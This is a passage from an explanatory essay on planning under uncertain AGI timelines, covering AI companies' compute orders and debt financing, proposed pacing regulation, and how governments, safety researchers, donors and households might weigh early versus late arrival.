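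Researchers can use spare capacity to train better models, so the risk of bankruptcy seems to explain Amodei's caution better than the ordinary cost of unused chips does.

Revenue did grow very fast after the interview. By September, the leading AI company, apparently Anthropic, had annualised revenue of about $65 billion. Tenfold yearly growth from $10 billion in January would have produced only about $50 billion by then. In May, SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic was renting computing power from it for $1.25 billion a month, which may mean that Anthropic's earlier orders had been too small. Growth then slowed in the third quarter, so a company that based its orders on the summer's figures could have ordered too much.

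### Losing ground to rivals

A shortage can cost much more than one year's lost profit. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst explains that if Anthropic runs short of computing power, it has to limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer and perhaps more expensive capacity elsewhere. Some of those customers will go to a rival and stay there.

Suppose each missing gigawatt in the example costs the company $5 billion in immediate profit and another $5 billion in future profits from customers who leave. The best order is now at the 40th percentile of demand, which is still 12 gigawatts. If the future loss is $7.5 billion instead, the percentile rises to just over 45%, and the best order jumps to 30 gigawatts. The jump is large because the example has only three levels of demand. With a smoother range, the order would rise gradually, but it would still depend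 heavily on the future loss, which nobody can measure well.

Amodei asked whether $1 trillion a year of computing power was much better than $300 billion. Patel said it was, if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei answered that the competitor might go bankrupt first.

Sarma and colleagues think firms may spend heavily even if they haven't concluded that AGI is close, because falling behind a rival that reaches it would be catastrophic. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a study of whether AI is a financial bubble, also calls the cloud companies' spending partly defensive, but warns that defensive spending can still destroy value. If five companies each order 30 gigawatts out of fear of the other four and sales then stall, all five will have spare capacity to rent out. Rental prices will fall, and a more cautious company could rent what it needs cheaply.

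According to research reviewed in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), enough uncertainty can make waiting worth more than getting ahead of a rival.

#### Paying for the right to cancel

A company can also pay more for a contract it can end early. InterCapital reports that Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is worth up to $45 billion and runs until May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice.

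Suppose the company in the example can get similar terms for an extra $1 billion a year per gigawatt. On those terms, it makes $4 billion from each gigawatt it uses and loses about $4 billion on each one it doesn't need, because it has to pay for three months before the contract ends. Ignoring rivals, its best plan is now to order 5 gigawatts on ordinary terms, which it will use even if sales stall, and 25 on flexible terms. This raises its average profit from $32 billion to $49 billion and gives it enough capacity if AGI arrives.

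The supplier will want a high price for taking on this risk, probably more than $1 billion. A clause that lets either side leave is also much less useful in a boom. If AGI arrived in 2028, SpaceX might want its chips back just when Anthropic needed them most.

### How much of the money is borrowed?

The hyperscalers have paid for most of their data centres with their own profits, but they now have much less cash to spare. For the four companies in Fitzgerald's table, free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and capital spending) fell from $209 billion to $62 billion over the past year. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion, according to Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026).

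Borrowing covers a growing share of the cost. The Bank of England published its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) on 26 November, and Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. With chipmakers and data-centre operators included, the industry is borrowing more than the British government.

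The Bank also estimated that hyperscalers' debts and other commitments, including leases, purchase agreements and guarantees, exceed $4 trillion (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026). This total is not a forecast of losses. The Bank is concerned that these arrangements connect so many companies and lenders that trouble in one market could spread to others, especially if investors lower their expectations for AI revenue. It also thinks AI borrowing may be pushing up real interest rates around the world.

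Lenders already charge weaker companies much more. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, reports that CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 recently traded at about 74 cents on the dollar. A buyer at that price would earn around 18% a year if CoreWeave repaid in full, compared with about 5% on US government bonds. Servers that CoreWeave buys in 2027 should last until about 2033, two years after the bonds are due. If the servers haven't earned enough by 2031 to repay the bonds, CoreWeave will need new loans on whatever terms lenders then offer.

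Anthropic can borrow more cheaply than its short history would suggest because its suppliers partly guarantee its debt. Epoch AI says Broadcom and Google have agreed to absorb part of lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. Forkast, a news site, puts Anthropic's chip-lease debt at $71 billion and says Broadcom supports roughly $30 billion of the safest part. These guarantees would be weakest in a slump in AI spending, when Broadcom would lose chip orders while having to cover Anthropic's payments.

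### Can doubtful investors delay AGI?

If investors doubt that AGI is near, they may charge AI companies more for capital. The companies would then build fewer data centres, AI would improve more slowly, and AGI would arrive later, making the investors' doubts partly self-fulfilling. The delay would be long only if higher financing costs slowed construction a lot and slower construction held back AI a lot.

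#### From dearer money to fewer data centres

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* gives a simple test of whether a data centre pays for itself:

yearly revenue ≥ purchase cost ÷ useful life + running costs + cost of capital × money invested

Suppose a company invests $60 billion in a data centre that costs $5 billion a year to run.

| Useful life | Cost of capital | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|---|
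| 6 years | 8% | $19.8 billion |
| 6 years | 12% | $22.2 billion |
| 6 years | 18% | $25.8 billion |
| 3 years | 8% | $29.8 billion |

Raising the cost of capital from 8% to 12% increases the revenue the data centre needs by 12%. A company whose revenue triples every year grows by that much in just over five weeks. Even at 18%, close to what CoreWeave's lenders now want, that growth would cover the increase in three months. The revenue needed rises far more if chips become obsolete after three years instead of six.

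This makes the first step look weak while revenue is growing fast. But investors are most likely to have doubts when growth slows, and lenders who are worried enough may refuse to lend at any interest rate.

The events of October suggest that doubts haven't yet slowed the hyperscalers much. Chittum reports that Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13%, or $500 billion, in a day after disappointing results. Alphabet kept its spending plan and still expects to spend significantly more in 2027. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because suppliers were late, and it still has more demand than it can meet. As long as companies can't get data centres fast enough, more expensive financing probably won't make much difference to their spending.

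Investors could have more influence next year. If the hyperscalers spend $1 trillion in 2027, that would be about $270 billion more than in 2026, an increase of over four times their latest annual free cash flow. Unless their other income grows very quickly, they would have to raise much more money from outside.

#### From fewer data centres to a later date

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much slower growth in computing power would delay AI progress. In their model, if computing power grows half as fast, so does the time horizon, which is the length of tasks AI can complete at a given success rate. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, AI succeeds half the time at month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 without the slowdown. For an 80% success rate on the same tasks, the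 delay is seven years.

In the earlier rough calculation, the time horizon doubles every four months and reaches a year of work in June 2029. Under the same rule, if the growth of computing power halves in January 2028, each later doubling takes eight months and the date moves to November 2030.

Better software could shorten that delay. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that software improvements make training about 3.5 times more efficient each year, so after two years a company could train an equally capable AI with about a twelfth of the computing power. If half of all progress came from software, and software kept improving at its old pace, the date in the example would move only to December 2029.

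But their model assumes that software progress wouldn't continue at its old pace, because researchers need ever more computing power to test new ideas. It therefore rules out an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families and found that time horizons rose fairly steadily with training compute. They don't consider the result decisive, and it doesn't show whether AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

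More efficient software also makes it harder to decide how much capacity to order. Meta expects to make its Muse AI more than ten times cheaper to run within a year. If each request takes a tenth of the computing power, it takes ten times as many requests to fill the same data centre. Cheaper AI might attract that many, but a company ordering capacity today has to guess whether it will.

Companies have already ordered most of the computing capacity that will open in 2027, so investors who lose confidence now can do little to delay a superhuman AI researcher that would otherwise arrive that year. Their loss of confidence should delay AGI more if it would otherwise arrive in the 2030s, after several more rounds of data centre construction.

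## How should governments, researchers and households plan for an uncertain date?

A precaution against early AGI is worth taking when the probability of early AGI is higher than the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. If it costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $20 million, the threshold is 5%. Someone who sees a 20% chance of early AGI and someone who sees a 50% chance should both take it, even if they disagree about the date. If it costs $7 million instead, the threshold is 35%, and only the second person should take it.

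People who plan for bad weather use the same rule. *GenCast* (2023), a paper about an AI weather model, puts the typical probability thresholds for preparing for severe weather at roughly 1% to 20%, so it often makes sense to prepare for a storm that probably won't come. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about disagreement. If 30% of experts said a plane would explode and 70% said it wouldn't, the lack of consensus would be a poor reason to board.

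In this rule, the loss includes only what the precaution would prevent. If the precaution works half the time, it prevents an average loss of 10 instead of 20, and the threshold rises to 10%. The probability also has to cover the same period as the cost. A 20% chance of AGI within five years is about 4% a year, so if the precaution costs 1 every year, the yearly chance is just below the 5% threshold.

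### Act now, or pay to keep the choice open?

Suppose a government could prevent a loss of 100 by spending 35 on an emergency programme. It could also spend 3 on drafting the law and hiring the inspectors, then start the programme only if it gets a clear warning that AGI is near. The table shows the average total cost, including any loss the government fails to prevent.

| Plan | 20% chance of early AGI | 50% chance of early AGI |
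|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 | 50 |
| Start the programme now | 35 | 35 |
| Prepare, and the warning always comes in time | 10 | 20.5 |
| Prepare, and the warning comes in time half the time | 16.5 | 36.75 |

The saving from being able to decide later is called option value. With a reliable warning, preparing is the best plan at both probabilities, even though the two forecasters would disagree about starting the programme today. If the warning is often late, the forecaster at 50% should start now. It may therefore be more useful for them to debate whether a warning will come in time than when AGI will arrive.

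In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive probably won't clear up until it is too late for anything but hasty measures. Governments also have to respond to warning signs when they come. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or when it has largely automated more than half of AI research. But they advise against treating such events as automatic triggers, because AI has already passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy changed little.

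Acting too early has drawbacks besides the money it costs. A rule written for today's AI may not suit the AI that eventually arrives, and Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody can count the inventions that a bad rule prevented. It therefore helps to test a plan against both an early and a late date. A country that stops training doctors because it expects AI to replace them by 2030 will be short of doctors in 2035 if the forecast is wrong. If AGI arrives in 2027, a government that intended to start hiring AI inspectors in 2029 will be unprepared.

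Mowshowitz argues that a plan for superintelligence isn't a good one if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback. Planning for a single period is risky too. Ord calculates that Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 gave transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next and 37% later. On that forecast, a government that planned only for the next term, the more likely of the two, would have had a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong period.

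### What can governments do before they know the date?

Some measures are useful no matter when AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues include among these technical expertise inside government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums where countries can coordinate. They would base safety rules on what AI can do in tests, and would base support for workers on what is happening to jobs. But governments would have to set up that support in advance, because improving unemployment insurance and retraining can take years of legislation and administration.

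Anthropic's chief executive made more demanding proposals at the end of November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law for companies that develop the most advanced AI. These companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk.

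Amodei also proposed a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much more capable model to help develop later ones. This suits an uncertain date rather well because the wait slows progress much more when AI is speeding up research dramatically, which is when a government would most want extra time. If AI is contributing little to research, researchers lose little by using a model that is three months older.

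Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much a wait would delay advanced AI if it began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model. A superhuman AI researcher would arrive about two months later, and top-expert-dominating AI three and a half to five months later. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts.

Anthropic has already taken some smaller steps. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will try a 14-day wait and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. Lifland estimates that the training delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The 14-day wait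 would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout.

Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an international deal, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Even if they agreed on when AGI would arrive without a slowdown, they would still disagree about how long to delay it.

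#### What does a delay cost?

Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. If AI could cure ageing and disease, people who die during a delay would miss the cure. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

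The threshold rule gives a rough estimate of how much a delay would have to lower the risk of human extinction to be worthwhile. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived, a five-month delay would lead to 25 million more deaths, or 0.3% of everyone alive. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.3 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to lower it by about 7 points.

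Five months of careful safety work could plausibly meet that standard, but might not if a less careful company caught up in the meantime. Bostrom warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

#### Is this regulatory capture?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. He argued that large AI companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance while small ones can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and half of revenue for one that earns $100 million.

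This is a serious objection to any rule that covers every AI developer, but a weaker one to rules that apply only to the most advanced models, as most of Amodei's would. Sacks was particularly worried about businesses that customise small models, and a law could exempt them. But the exemption might leave some risks unregulated, since safety campaigners also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify.

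Amodei's motives don't settle the matter either way. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning it and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Anthropic's lead is a reason for someone else to write the rules. So far the industry has mostly regulated itself. The leading companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House in September, and by early December Congress had passed no new law.

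*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather make companies pay for the harm their products cause. The European Union's strict product liability rules take effect on 9 December. Liability has an advantage when the date is uncertain, because nobody has to forecast anything and a company that causes no harm pays no damages. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages is weakest for the largest disasters, and nobody could claim damages after human extinction.

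Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and would let states pass stricter laws than the federal one in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### Should safety researchers choose quick or slow projects?

A slow project loses much of its value if AGI arrives before it pays off. Suppose a quick project is sure to finish in time. If there is a 20% chance that AGI comes before the slow one pays off, the slow one has to be 1.25 times as valuable to be the better choice. At 50% it has to be twice as valuable, and at 80% five times.

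People's best option is often several times better than their second best, so a slow project can easily pass this test. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for AGI timelines. His examples include doctorates, major career changes and founding a new research field. He also thinks early work deserves some extra weight, because fewer people are working on AI safety now than probably will be later.

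Research done too early may also address the wrong question. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord calls this nearsightedness, and thought it could make specific research less than a tenth as valuable as the same work done later. The problem is smaller for building skills, raising money and recruiting researchers, because people can redirect those resources once they know what the problem is. He therefore recommended concentrating on these activities for about a decade, then moving towards research on specific risks.

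That advice assumed human-level AI around 2040 or 2050. People who followed it would have had only about three years for the second stage if AGI comes in 2027, and two decades if it comes in 2045.

A research community can divide its work between early and late dates in a way that one person can't. Some people can study how to control the models that companies are using now, while others train students who will be useful in 2035. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI but said he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months. He thinks governments should also plan for both, preparing for an early arrival while building institutions and treaties that may take many years.

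### Should philanthropists spend now or later?

A donor who expects AGI soon has less time to spend money usefully. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder trying to make AGI go well. The table shows roughly what share of its money the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

| Median AGI date | If safety is easy | If it is moderately hard | If it is hard |
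|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

Short timelines favour faster spending in every column. The effect is largest when safety is hard, because success is then unlikely until the funder has paid for a great deal of preparation. If AGI is decades away, it makes sense to let the money grow until it can cover that preparation, but there is no time to do so if AGI is close.

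The inputs are mostly guesses, but getting the spending rate exactly right may not matter much. The best schedule usually did only 5% to 15% better than spending only each year's investment returns. A late warning made a bigger difference. Results were 36% better than with no warning when the funder learned that AGI was six months away and could spend a tenth of its money in that time. This is another case of option value, and it depends on having good projects ready to fund at short notice.

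Some donors have already changed their plans. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives shorter timelines as one reason for making grants faster. The funder is on track to give away $2 billion this year, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. In July it gave $1 billion to GiveWell, which mostly funds global health charities. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* quotes the funder warning that much of the money it expects depends on "extremely volatile assets", which the article takes to mean AI wealth. Donors who hold AI shares have another reason not to wait, since a crash could leave them with much less to give.

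Timelines can also affect which health projects to fund. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* models the choice between charities that help people within a year and charities whose benefits take longer. Suppose a clinic provides one unit of benefit a year for 20 years, but AGI would make it unnecessary. If AGI has a 2% chance of arriving each year, the clinic provides about 17 units on average. At 10% a year it provides about 9, so a charity that delivers 12 units immediately would be the better choice.

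### Should households save more or less?

Early AGI could be a reason to save more or less, depending on what it does to wages, investment returns and people's chances of survival. Suppose a household earns 100 this decade and expects to earn the same in the next, after inflation. It has no savings, isn't impatient, and can save or borrow at a real interest rate of zero. Suppose also that an extra dollar is worth half as much to the household when it is twice as rich.

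| What the household expects next decade | Saving this decade |
|---|---|
| No change | 0 |
| Wages fall to 40 | 30 |
| A 20% chance that wages fall to 40 | 11 |
| Wages rise to 160 | Borrows 30 |
| Wages stay the same, but savings double in value | 25 |
| A 50% chance that money becomes useless | Borrows 33 |
| A 10% chance that wages fall to 40 and a 10% chance that money becomes useless | 2 |

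A 20% chance of lower wages leads the household to save more than a fifth of what it would save if the fall were certain, because the extra money is worth most if wages do fall. In the last row, the effects of two fears about AI on saving almost cancel out, so the household would save about as much as one that had never heard of AGI.

Higher returns don't always encourage saving. A household that expects no wages next decade would save 50 whether or not that money would double by then, because each dollar saved would earn more but the household would need to save fewer of them, and the two effects cancel out. If the benefit of extra money fell faster as the household got richer (a γ of 2 in the interest-rate formula), the prospect of doubling its money would lower its saving to about 41.

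#### Debt

The same beliefs about AGI can make debt look attractive or risky. If AGI brings fast growth and high interest rates, someone with a fixed-rate loan keeps paying the lower rate, while someone with a variable-rate loan pays more. But if AGI lowers wages, both kinds of loan become harder to repay. A $1,500 monthly payment is 30% of a $5,000 monthly income, but 60% if that income falls to $2,500. Even if AGI eventually made everyone rich, people who missed mortgage payments before then could lose their homes.

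Borrowing in the expectation that money will soon be useless is expensive if the forecast is wrong. At 9% interest, someone who borrows $20,000 and repays nothing owes about $47,000 after ten years.

#### Training and careers

Training is a slow project too. Suppose a three-year degree costs $90,000, including lost wages, and adds $15,000 a year to someone's pay, while a one-year course costs $20,000 and adds $6,000 a year. Both raises last 40 years unless AGI ends them. The table shows the average gain from each, minus its cost and ignoring interest.

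| Chance each year that AGI arrives | Degree | One-year course |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | +$301,000 | +$143,000 |
| 10% | +$18,000 | +$33,000 |
| 20% | −$52,000 | +$4,000 |

If AGI has a 2% chance of arriving each year, and so is likely to be decades away, choosing the short course over the degree would cost $158,000 on average. If the yearly chance is 20%, and AGI is likely to come soon, choosing the degree would cost $56,000 on average. Someone who thinks these two cases are about equally likely should therefore lean towards the degree.

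AGI may not wipe out the extra pay that a degree brings. If AI can prepare accounts but can't check stock in a warehouse, people who can do both might earn more until robots can check the stock. Skills that are useful in several jobs are also valuable because nobody knows which jobs will last. And a degree may be worth having for reasons other than pay.

### What if short timelines turn out to be wrong?

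People who act on short timelines may give up projects they would have had time to finish. Ord, for example, nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book about risks to humanity's survival, because he thought AGI might be too close. He wrote it anyway, and people working on those risks have since told him that it inspired them. He later held off writing another book, again because he thought AGI might be too close.

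Ord now thinks he was wrong to treat the risk of running out of time as a nearly decisive reason not to write a new book. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect, and he thinks there is about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive in that time. A new book would therefore keep about 80% of the value it would have had without that risk.

Supporters of precautions can reply that a good policy will waste some effort. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20 if AGI comes early, which has a 20% chance of happening. On average, four out of five such precautions will be unnecessary, but all five together cost 5 and prevent a loss of 20. Ord's unwritten book is therefore a poor argument against cheap precautions, though it is a good one against giving up valuable long-term projects too easily.

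False alarms can also damage the credibility of those who raise them. Ord expects some people to dismiss worries about AI if 2027 passes quietly, because they mistook the *AI 2027* scenario for a firm prediction. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of AGI by a certain year has less to explain if it hasn't arrived by then than one who predicted it for that year.

The reply has limits when the possible loss is enormous. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can justify almost any amount of safety spending by pointing to a small chance of catastrophe. If the loss is human extinction, the threshold is so low that the rule seems to justify nearly any measure, including contradictory ones, such as pausing to prevent a catastrophe and racing ahead so that a less careful country doesn't cause one. Supporters of each measure have to show how much it lowers the chance of catastrophe before anyone can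 use the rule to choose between them.
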